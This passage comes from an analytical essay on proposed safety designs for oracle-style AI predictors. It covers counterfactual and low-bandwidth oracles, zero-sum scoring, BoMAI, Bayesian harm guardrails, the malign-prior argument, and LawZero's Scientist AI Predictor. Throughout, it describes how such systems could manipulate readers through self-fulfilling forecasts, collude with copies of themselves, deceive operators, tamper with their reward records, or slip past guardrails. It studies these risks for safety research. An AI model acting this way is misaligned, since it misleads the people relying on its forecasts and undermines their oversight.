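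The reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is the score and *I* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. To maximise this, the oracle should report the probability of the event given that nobody reads its answer. If the start-up has a 0.3 chance of success when the founder hears nothing, the oracle should report 0.3. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst about the oracle's abilities. Even an oracle that could write a message persuading people to release it would gain no reward by doing so, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the message.

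They tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 on its own made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. A public prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on the answers nobody saw but not on the public ones, which is what the design should produce.

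The questions must be ones an automatic system can score. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, somebody has to try the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has read the oracle's advice. People also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow. If one question in a hundred leads to an erasure, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the world model the oracle plans with, so people would not lose any real answers.

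Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong situation, because it assumes the founder never reads it when she was always going to. When she reads the answer of 0.3, her actual chance becomes 0.22.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* contains a good reply, which is that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false. Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment that has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and will cancel it if the oracle puts the risk at 1 per cent or more. Any answer of 1 per cent or more makes the risk zero, because the laboratory cancels, and any lower answer lets the experiment go ahead with a risk of 40 per cent. No answer is self-consistent, but the laboratory needs to hear the counterfactual answer of 40 per cent. If the laboratory became gradually less likely to proceed as the announced risk rose, there would be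 a self-consistent answer, but it would be low enough to leave some chance of the experiment going ahead. Heitzig's objection therefore applies strongly to the founder, who wants to know what will actually happen, but only weakly to warnings, which matter more for existential risk.

The larger difficulty is that the safety argument assumes an oracle that cares only about its reward in the current episode and can't tamper with the scoring. If training instead produced an oracle with some preference about the world, and one answer in a hundred were erased, a slanted answer would have a 1 per cent chance of lowering its score and a 99 per cent chance of influencing its readers. The design gives an oracle that seeks only its current reward no reason to manipulate anyone, but we can't tell from the design whether a trained model is that kind of oracle.

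### Allowing only a few answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a short list that people have judged safe. People read every answer and reward the oracle based on what happens next, so it can handle questions that are hard to score automatically. For example, a funder could ask which research project is most promising, fund both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

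Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers stops it from composing a persuasive message, but it can still choose between self-fulfilling answers. If the founder allows only 0.1 and 0.9, either answer will come true, so a single bit is enough to settle the fate of her company. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. The founder's question fails this test. If nobody hears the answer, 0.1 is better, with an expected loss of 0.25 compared with 0.57 for 0.9. If people do hear it, both have an expected loss of 0.09. Applying the test to a real question requires some knowledge of how people would respond, which is often the hardest thing to predict.

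The oracle must also maximize only its next reward, or it could spread a dangerous message over many answers. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people consider any 5-bit message safe but need one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If they can't check the first half separately, the two oracles could together produce a dangerous message. Inspecting the list of safe answers wouldn't reveal whether two trained models would do this.

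### Asking about each possible response

A prediction affects events through what its readers do. The founder could therefore ask for her chance of success if she sells to hospitals and her chance if she sells to schools. Each answer describes a world she might end up in, which deals with much of Heitzig's objection.

But this gives the oracle a new way to influence her. Suppose her true chance of success is 50 per cent with hospitals and 25 per cent with schools, and the oracle's logarithmic loss depends only on its prediction for the plan she picks. If the oracle is honest, she picks hospitals and its expected loss is 0.69. If it falsely puts hospitals at 20 per cent but is honest about schools, she picks schools and its expected loss is only 0.56, because the outcome with schools is easier to predict. The numbers come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, who proved that no scoring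 rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive to lie for a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids the result by using two or more predictors. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. A predictor gains nothing by making the event more predictable, because that helps every predictor equally. The founder takes the most favourable prediction for each plan and picks the plan that looks best.

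Suppose both predictors report 20 per cent for hospitals. The founder picks schools, and each predictor scores zero. But if one of them switches to the honest 50 per cent, she picks hospitals, and the honest predictor outscores the other by 0.22. The two false reports are therefore not an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no predictor could do better by changing only its own report. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the founder picks the better plan and receives honest predictions about it. Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

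Hudson tested the method with small networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained alone became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation from networks that had already learned it. Because Hudson's setup directly rewarded influence over the decision, the experiment is a good test of the remedy, but it isn't evidence about how often ordinary training leads to manipulation.

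The list of actions also has to be detailed. If the founder asks only about hospitals and schools, a gloomy forecast for hospitals can still discourage her from working hard after she chooses them. A longer list is manageable because she can repeatedly compare two halves and keep the better one, which takes ten comparisons for a thousand plans. But a forecast for the whole public would have to cover everyone's responses.

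The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and aims only to maximize its score. But two copies of one model would probably share any hidden preference that training had given it. If that preference was for the founder to choose schools, both could report 20 per cent for hospitals, and each would forgo the 0.22 it could gain by reporting the true probability. Both would score zero, the same as if both were honest.

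### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that answers influence people and tries to remove the oracle's choice of answer. His oracle announces a set of probabilities determined by a published rule. Let *f*(*C*) be the actual probability when the oracle announces the set *C*. Announcing the empty set means declining to answer, so *f*(∅) is the no-information baseline, here 0.3.

It isn't enough to require that *f*(*C*) belongs to *C*. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass, but they have no members in common, so there is no smallest set that passes and somebody would still have to choose. Heitzig therefore adds that readers may narrow the answer down and act on any part of it. He defines

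*F*(*C*) = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*},

which collects the actual probabilities that result from every part of *C*, including the empty part. An answer is strongly self-consistent if *F*(*C*) = *C*. The oracle reports the smallest such set, known as the least fixed point.

A smallest strongly self-consistent set exists. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging *C* can only enlarge *F*(*C*). Let *M* be the intersection of all sets *C* for which *F*(*C*) lies inside *C*. There is at least one such *C*, the set of all numbers from 0 to 1. Since *M* lies inside each such *C*, *F*(*M*) lies inside *F*(*C*) and therefore inside *C*. This holds for every such *C*, so *F*(*M*) lies inside *M*. Applying *F* again shows that *F*(*M*) is itself one of these sets, so *M* lies inside *F*(*M*) and the two are equal. Every other strongly self-consistent set is also one of these sets, so *M* is the smallest.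 This is an instance of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, and it doesn't require *f* to be continuous.

To compute the set, the oracle starts from the empty set and applies *F* repeatedly. The first step gives {0.3}. The second adds *f*({0.3}), which is 0.22, and the third adds the responses to every subset of {0.22, 0.3}. Each step produces a finite set, but the numbers added may approach a limit without reaching it. Heitzig adds such limits to the set and proves that, if *f* responds continuously to changes in the announced set, the result is the least fixed point among sets that include their limits.

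The result can still be awkward to report. In Heitzig's worked example, the baseline is 0.4 and ambiguity unsettles the founder, so a wide range moves her chances towards the baseline. The answer is every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40.

Requiring the answer to be an interval is tidier, but his simple formula for it needs further assumptions. The probability that results from announcing a single number must vary continuously with that number and never fall as it rises. The start-up's *f* satisfies both conditions. Any probability that results from announcing a range must also be one that announcing some single number in the range would produce. The unsettled founder in the worked example breaks this last condition, but it would hold if she and her investors treated any range as they would treat its midpoint.

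With that assumption and a baseline of 0.3, the oracle only has to follow single numbers, each the response to the one before: 0.30, 0.22, 0.17, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 and so on towards 0.1. The answer is the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. The upper end is what the counterfactual oracle would have said, and the lower end is the self-consistent answer that people reach from there. The oracle leaves out 0.9, although announcing 0.9 would make it true and the founder would surely prefer it. Heitzig's alternative rule treats all self-consistent single numbers alike by including every one, but the resulting interval, from 0.1 to 0.9, would give her very little information.

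The general rule covers warnings, but the interval formula doesn't, because announcing a higher risk makes the disaster less likely. If the laboratory cancels its experiment whenever the answer includes 40 per cent, the least fixed point is {0, 0.4}. This is sensible, because the risk is 40 per cent if the laboratory ignores the warning and zero if it heeds it.

Bengio and colleagues' scaffold could use Heitzig's rule as one of its audited criteria for selecting among consistent answers. But the rule removes the system's discretion only if the system estimates *f* honestly. With a baseline of 0.79, the founder hears "0.1 to 0.79", and with a baseline of 0.81, she hears "0.81 to 0.9". A system that could shift the baseline by two percentage points would therefore keep much of the choice that the rule was supposed to remove. This would be hard to detect, because outcomes can be observed only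 for the announcement that the oracle makes. Heitzig takes *f* as given and lists estimating it for other announcements as an open problem.

### Whether training produces the incentive

Hudson lists several ways an oracle could come to exploit its influence over outcomes without anyone intending it. The model might search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or developers might select models by how well they forecast after release. A model trained entirely on historical data might also start using its influence once it could tell that people were acting on its predictions. Its training record would not help anyone foresee this, because no answer in that record affected an outcome.

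Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the method of selection can matter as much as the loss. They had a simple program predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. They then added a loophole. If the program guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, it lost accuracy immediately, but the first number became perfectly predictable on the next step.

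Learners did not exploit the loophole under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to exploit the loophole, although the loss was the same as before. In a second test, which did not select among learners, a learner designed to maximize only its immediate reward gave up some of it for later rewards in three of five runs.

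Their remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own changes. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the readers' interests drift faster. The programs were tiny, so passing such a test is weak evidence about a large model. The failures are more informative, because examining the loss formula alone would not have revealed them. If a company trained an oracle with an impeccable scoring rule and then, every few months, kept whichever version had forecast best since its release, it would be selecting for influence over events as well as for accuracy.

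## Proofs about idealised question-answerers

Another group of theorems concerns what an oracle would come to believe, and most assume an ideal Bayesian learner. Such a learner has a list of hypotheses about the world and updates the probability of each one exactly after every observation. No computer could do this with a list long enough to describe the real world, but the proofs are still useful because they show which dangers would remain even if the learner reasoned perfectly.

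The most general list contains every computer program. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for this list, which *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes as

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)).

The sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with the string *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. Shortening a program by one bit doubles its weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. To find the probability that a given bit comes next, the learner divides *M* of the string with that bit added by *M* of the string so far. If any program generates the data, the predictions converge on the right probabilities. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this holds even if the choice of programming language is terrible.

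### A system in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an ideal learner that should eventually have no reason to seek power in the outside world. The learner, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode ends after a fixed number of exchanges, and the operator may then leave. If the operator opens the door early, the episode ends and BoMAI gets zero reward for every remaining exchange. BoMAI chooses its text to maximise its reward in the current episode only.

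In some episodes a human mentor chooses the text instead, and BoMAI learns from the results. The more information BoMAI expects to gain from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over. It starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the handovers become rare. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its hypotheses include the truth.

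BoMAI would get no reward from a plan to take over the world, because the plan could not begin until the operator left, and by then he would have given all the rewards for that episode. However, the computer stores those rewards in its memory, and BoMAI has to learn what its reward is. It might be the number the operator types, or it might be the number in a certain memory cell, which somebody could change later. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses predict the same data, so BoMAI can't learn from experience which is correct. If it believed the memory-cell hypothesis, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside that would alter the cell.

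Cohen and colleagues therefore use the prior to favour the harmless hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program that simulates the room and the world around it. The program can use only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode, but its memory is unlimited between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If outside events can affect an episode's rewards, the program has to simulate those events before it can output the rewards, which should take extra cells. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can do that work later. Suppose the frozen-world program needs 1,000 cells and the memory-cell program needs 1,010. With β at one half, the frozen-world program starts with 1,024 times as much weight, and with β at one tenth, ten billion times as much.

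The proof depends on Cohen and colleagues' Space Requirements Assumption. Under this assumption, any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which BoMAI can affect its current rewards through the outside world uses more working memory than the true hypothesis. Given enough episodes, BoMAI's leading hypothesis becomes accurate about the results of BoMAI's behaviour. If β is small enough, the leading hypothesis also very probably comes to use no more memory than the true one. The assumption implies that no such dangerous hypothesis can meet both conditions, so after some episode BoMAI never plans with one again.

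The evidence for the assumption is thin. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked at small neural networks that had performed well on ten simulated control tasks. Networks for bigger tasks were generally wider, from 8 units for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. But an easier walking task, also with 24 variables, took only 400 units, so difficulty seems to matter as well as size. Programmers also chose these widths. Cohen and colleagues claimed only to have shown that the assumption is testable, and suggested comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

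Even if the assumption is true, BoMAI could still be dishonest. In the online discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai imagined asking BoMAI whether a set of symptoms called for emergency treatment. If the right answer was yes, BoMAI would say no, because otherwise the operator would leave and the rewards would stop. Cohen and colleagues consider deception by BoMAI tolerable because people could discover it and adjust the set-up. That seems reasonable for a faulty mathematical proof, but not for advice about an irreversible experiment. Because BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, it also has no reason to warn anyone of a disaster.

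Another participant pointed out that a proof about the limit assumes nothing irreversible goes wrong before then. Cohen and colleagues make no formal claim about this earlier period. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door stops its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many episodes must pass before an operator can relax.

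### Bounding the probability of harm

BoMAI is safe only once a harmless hypothesis has come out on top. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for a guardrail that works while several theories are still plausible. Suppose a laboratory will run an experiment only if the risk of disaster is below 5 per cent, and its oracle is considering three theories:

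| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of disaster under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1% | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.30 | 1% | 0.0030 |
| C | 0.10 | 30% | 0.0300 |

Adding up the products gives an average risk of about 3.4 per cent, so a guardrail that uses the average approves the experiment. The cautious rule uses the risk under the theory with the largest product, which is C, so it puts the risk at 30 per cent and blocks the experiment. Blocking the experiment is unnecessary if A is true, because it is then nearly harmless, but approving it when C is true means accepting six times the permitted risk.

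Bengio and colleagues first assume that the observations are independent draws from the true theory, that no two theories are identical, and that the true theory has a nonzero prior probability. The true theory then eventually has a higher posterior than any rival. From that point on, the theory selected by the cautious rule has a posterior no higher than the true theory's, but its product is at least as large. Its risk must therefore be at least as high as the true risk, so the rule never understates the danger. The theorem doesn't establish when that point arrives. If C were true but had a posterior of only 0.005, and B had a posterior of 0.395, the rule would select B and approve the experiment.

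An AI system that acts also affects what it observes next, so its data are not independent. The true theory may then never become more probable than its rivals, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. Bengio and colleagues consider *W*, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Because the true theory generates the data, *W* doesn't rise on average. They compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a price ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty, since otherwise an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling if the price reached that level. So with at least 95 per cent probability, the posterior of the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior.

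The cautious rule for dependent data ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest risk estimate among the theories it keeps. With α at 0.05, it keeps all three of the laboratory's theories and blocks the experiment. With α at 0.2, it drops C and approves the experiment. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never understates the risk of any action at any time. If the three theories started out equally probable, an α of 0.05 would make this guarantee about 85 per cent reliable, and 99 per cent reliability would require an α below about 0.0033.

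Realistic priors require a very small α. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and starts with a weight of 2^−100, a 99 per cent guarantee needs an α below about 8 × 10^−33. The guardrail would then have to take extremely improbable theories into account, and some of them would probably predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

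The rule handles tampering better than BoMAI does. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when instruments record harm make the same predictions until the instruments fail. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set, so the rule doesn't have to choose between them. If the theory about real harm predicts that tampering causes harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

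Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten possible features, and its average payout is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The player considers 1,024 theories, one for each possible list. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the levers that pay best are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

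A guardrail that knew the hidden list almost eliminated explosions when it permitted only a small risk per pull. When it permitted a 10 per cent risk, explosions were common, as expected, because 25 pulls at that risk would give a 93 per cent chance of at least one. The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion at strict limits but allowed many at looser ones. The cautious rule blocked almost everything when α was near zero, so the player rarely died but earned little, and it blocked very little when α was near one. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

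This result only weakly supports the cautious rule. Each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing if α is above about 0.001. The guarantee therefore probably didn't cover the settings that let the player earn a reasonable amount. With a large α, the rule usually underestimated the risk of levers that had an even chance of exploding.

### Hypotheses that contain strategic agents

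In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a simplicity prior over all programs might give a lot of weight to hypotheses containing agents with plans of their own. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops his argument with examples.

Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws. A civilisation might evolve in one of these universes and want to influence others. It could work out that people elsewhere make important decisions using predictors with this prior. It could then arrange matter at the spot from which the program reads its output, so that the program correctly predicted what those people observed. The predictor would treat this program like any other hypothesis with an excellent record. When a decisive question came up, the civilisation would supply whatever answer served its purposes.

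An honest hypothesis has to specify our physical laws and the place in our universe where the oracle's data appear. The rival specifies simpler laws and a place to read the output, and the civilisation does everything else, including deciding which data to predict. Nobody knows which program is shorter. If the rival is shorter, it starts with more weight and keeps that advantage for as long as it predicts correctly. Each false prediction reduces its weight, so it can mislead people only a limited number of times, but a single false prediction might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

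In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agenda is penalised twice, because it makes a theory longer and its predictions worse. This works against an honest theory with an agenda added, but not against Christiano's rival program, whose agents arise from its physical laws without any extra bits and whose predictions can be perfect until the decisive question. A better defence in the proposal is that its theories are sparse networks of causes and effects instead of arbitrary programs. Such networks may have no short way of describing a universe with a civilisation in it.

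*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* is a debate about whether a civilisation simulated by a predictor could have enough computing power to manipulate it. The civilisation would have to understand what the predictor will do, while the predictor is itself simulating the civilisation. One side argues that the manipulation works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes much less computing power than using it. The other side replies that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

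The argument is a serious problem for exact inference over all programs, but much less worrying for a trained network, which has a fixed amount of computation for each answer and could hardly simulate the evolution of a civilisation. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more realistic version. Suppose people ask a predictive model for a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI, dated one year from now. The model might predict that the most likely author of such a document is a deceptive AI, and output what that AI would write to manipulate its readers. This only requires the model to predict that such AIs may soon exist.

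### Imitating people

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject Christiano's argument and five others as reasons to fear a system that only imitates humans. They argue that no human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so a system that did this would be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate well. Most of the opposing arguments involve a subroutine taking control of the imitator. They reply that a subroutine that made the system behave unlike a human would make its predictions worse, so a good learner should discard it.

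An older paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), shows how an imitator can be protected while it is still learning. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do. If three models put the probability of an action at 50, 40 and 0 per cent, the imitator never takes that action unless the person chooses it. A strategic hypothesis can therefore make the imitator ask more questions, but it can't make it do something that an accurate model in the set rules out.

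This is probably the best answer to Christiano, and it partly applies to the cautious harm guardrail. As long as the true theory stays in the set, a strategic theory can't make a dangerous action look safe, but it can still make safe actions look dangerous, so it might influence people by blocking every option except the one it favours.

A weakness of the argument from history is that no human has ever had the power to take over the world alone, so we don't know what people would do with it. The record is also more reassuring about extinction than about tyranny, because hardly anyone has wanted to kill the whole human race, but plenty of people have wanted to rule it. Permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe.

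The argument also covers only pure imitation. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the leading language models learn to imitate text and then go through reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying too far from the imitator. The paper shows that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the imitator is Bayesian, because such an imitator has to give some probability to strange behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. If it gives a strange action one chance in a thousand, the penalty for taking that action is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. A pure imitator avoids this problem, but its answers would be about as good as those of the people it imitates, and most supporters of tool AI want much better answers.

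### From exact inference to a trained network

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to prove a bound for a trained predictor and leave safety in the limit to an appendix. A real network has limited data and a limited range of hypotheses, and it only approximates Bayes' rule. Any of these limitations can stop theorems about ideal learners from applying to it.

Limited data matter most for rare events. Suppose the true accident rate is one in 1,000 and a rival theory puts it at one in 10,000. On average, an ideal learner needs about 4,900 observations to shift the odds by a factor of 1,000 towards the truth. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would need about 490,000. Nobody can observe human extinction and then update on it, so the learner has to rely on indirect evidence. If two theories differ only about whether some new experiment would kill everyone, no safe observation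 will separate them.

If the list of hypotheses leaves out the truth, a learner can become almost certain of something false. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two theories. For instance, one theory could be that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the other that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. An excess of 100 heads over tails would be quite ordinary after 10,000 tosses, and it would lead the learner to favour the 60 per cent theory by about 4 × 10^17 to one. As the tosses continued, the learner would go back and forth between the two theories forever. The cautious rule can't help if every theory on the list is wrong about the harm.

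Solomonoff's prior includes every computable hypothesis, but nobody can compute it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that its defenders can't answer this by pointing to computable approximations, because these do not always converge with one another as the data accumulate. Designers also face a trade-off, because a list of hypotheses broad enough to be sure of including the truth also includes Christiano's simulated civilisations, and narrowing the list to exclude them may well exclude the truth.

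Finally, a network's estimates contain errors, and an agent's search can find them. Suppose a guardrail badly underestimates the risk of one action in 10,000. This hardly matters if people propose actions at random. But an agent that searches a million actions for the most rewarding one that passes the guardrail will come across about a hundred misjudged actions. If dangerous actions tend to be rewarding, it will often choose one of these. The cautious rule also depends on estimating which improbable theories belong in the set, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

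## The 2026 safety argument for the Scientist AI predictor

Theorems about ideal learners leave open whether anyone could train a real network that stays harmless despite its errors. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a safety argument for such a network, the Predictor, which LawZero wants to make the core of its Scientist AI. They conclude that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm through goals of its own, even if training stops before the network is accurate. The proof is a few lines long and depends on two numbers that nobody can calculate. Most of the argument therefore consists of reasons, based on the system's design, to think those numbers are small.

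### Learning from text without imitating it

The Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but of each possible next word. If its training text includes a lot of flat-earth writing, it learns to continue such writing with more flat-earth claims.

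To avoid this, an automated process that Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation turns all the training text into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven theorem. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records what a source said, when and where. For example, a sentence from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ becomes "the Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s²", which is true whether or not the Earth does.

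Such records alone would only teach the Predictor who says what. So whenever a record contains a claim X, training also makes the Predictor estimate the probability that X is true. X is then a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which helps explain what people do observe. Suppose the Predictor starts by giving a 10 per cent probability to the claim that a certain solvent damages the liver, and estimates that a toxicologist would assert this 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false. If three toxicologists asserted it independently, the probability would rise to 75 per cent. If two of them had merely copied the first, it would rise only to 25 per cent. A model that imitates what people say would probably repeat the claim in both cases.

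Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that factual variables will provide most of the explanation for the data, because one fact about a solvent can account for statements in many journals and languages. They also assume that the Predictor will learn to treat "X is true" the way people mean it, although it could instead learn to treat the phrase as "respectable sources would say X". Measurements and proofs would correct that mistake in chemistry or arithmetic. On a question such as what a foreign government intends, nearly all the records are communication acts, so the mistake could persist. They propose checking for it with pairs of queries that put the same claim in factual and reported form, or in two languages. Developers also have to train the Predictor on contextualised data from the start, so they can't begin with an existing language model.

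A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might bear on a query. Asked about the solvent, it might propose that a liver enzyme turns the solvent into a poison. The Predictor gives each proposed statement a probability, and the system averages its answers over several sets of proposals. The Explainer can propose unlikely statements without having to be trusted, because far-fetched ones get a low probability. However, the average can't account for a danger that the Explainer never proposes.

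### Keeping consequences out of the score

Training minimises an objective that is zero only when the Predictor's answers match the Bayesian posterior on a fixed set of records. Training must not reward, rank or select a Predictor for the effects of its released answers. LawZero illustrates the danger of doing so with a Brazilian footballer predicting the result of his own match. He can forecast a defeat and then play badly. This helps him only if somebody scores his forecast after the match, whereas the Predictor is scored against records that existed before it gave any answers.

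The rule also covers the choice among saved versions of the network, so developers can't keep whichever version has forecast best since release. They can add what happened after release to the records for the next training run. The rule may still leave a gap between runs. If a company trains a new Predictor every year and abandons any design whose forecasts disappointed its customers, it is selecting for consequences even if every run obeys the rule.

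The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Someone can ask how likely a petrol shortage would be if the system announced a 90 per cent chance of one. The Predictor treats the announcement as an outside action that can change the future but not the past. The scaffold then searches for a self-consistent announcement, one whose stated probability matches the forecast given that announcement.

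### The guardrail

The scaffold also screens answers before releasing them. The designers first describe a harmful event *H* in words. The scaffold then queries the Predictor for two probabilities of *H*, one if people receive the answer and one if they don't. It withholds the answer if the log-odds of the first probability exceed those of the second by α or more, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

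In LawZero's example, a user states that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent probability that the steps will succeed, and a 30 per cent probability of harm if the user learns that estimate. If the probability of harm would otherwise be 1 per cent, revealing the estimate raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.7, and any sensible guardrail would withhold it.

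The guardrail is very sensitive when the initial risk is small because it measures changes in log-odds. With α at 0.69, it blocks any answer that doubles the odds of *H*, even from one in a billion to two in a billion. But if the risk is already 30 per cent, an answer that raises it to 40 per cent increases the log-odds by only 0.44, so the guardrail releases it. A government using the system during a crisis might want that answer blocked. The comparison also relies on silence being safe, which is doubtful if a reactor operator is waiting for advice during an accident.

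Small increases can also add up. A hundred answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.05 could together raise them by 5, multiplying the odds by about 150. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. They assume that the ideal posterior, with the same guardrail, would stay within this limit.

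The safety argument treats any probability below a small floor as equal to the floor, which keeps the log-odds finite. If the floor were one in a million, a rise in the probability of human extinction from one in a billion to one in ten million would count as no rise. Anyone applying the argument to existential risk would need a much lower floor.

### Shuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence-invariance. A shuffle σ is a one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past as it was and preserves the prior probability of every event. A Predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

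*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*),

where σ*y* is the event that *y* becomes after the shuffle. For example, if exchanging heads and tails in tomorrow's coin toss is a shuffle, the Predictor must give both the same probability. The ideal posterior always passes this test. It is a ratio of prior probabilities, and a shuffle changes neither those probabilities nor the data.

The paper's main example is a counter that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor announces the probability of an upward step. Any announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual probability, and a more extreme one has the same effect as the nearer limit. A Predictor that favoured 10 could therefore steer the counter towards it, without ever making an incorrect forecast, by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

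Exchanging up and down everywhere, in the announcements as well as the movements, is a shuffle. An invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

*Q*(up | *z*) = *Q*(down | −*z*) = 1 − *Q*(up | −*z*).

This means *b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*), where *b*(*z*) is the amount by which *Q*(up | *z*) exceeds 1/2. For example, any upward push at 3 must come with an equal downward push at −3. The table applies this condition to three ways of steering the counter.

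| Announced probability of "up" at | −12 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 12 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards +10 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | No |
| Steering towards 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes |
| Steering towards +10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Yes |

The paper states that the definition doesn't prevent steering towards a target that the shuffle leaves in place, such as zero. It also states that the protection depends on how many shuffles map an event to a separate, equally probable one that the query language can describe, but Bengio and colleagues don't analyse that number. The table's last row shows a related weakness, since an invariant Predictor can keep the counter about 10 away from zero as long as it favours neither side.

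These limits make it hard to tell how much the symmetry protects against human extinction, which has no obvious counterpart that is equally probable and can be put into words.

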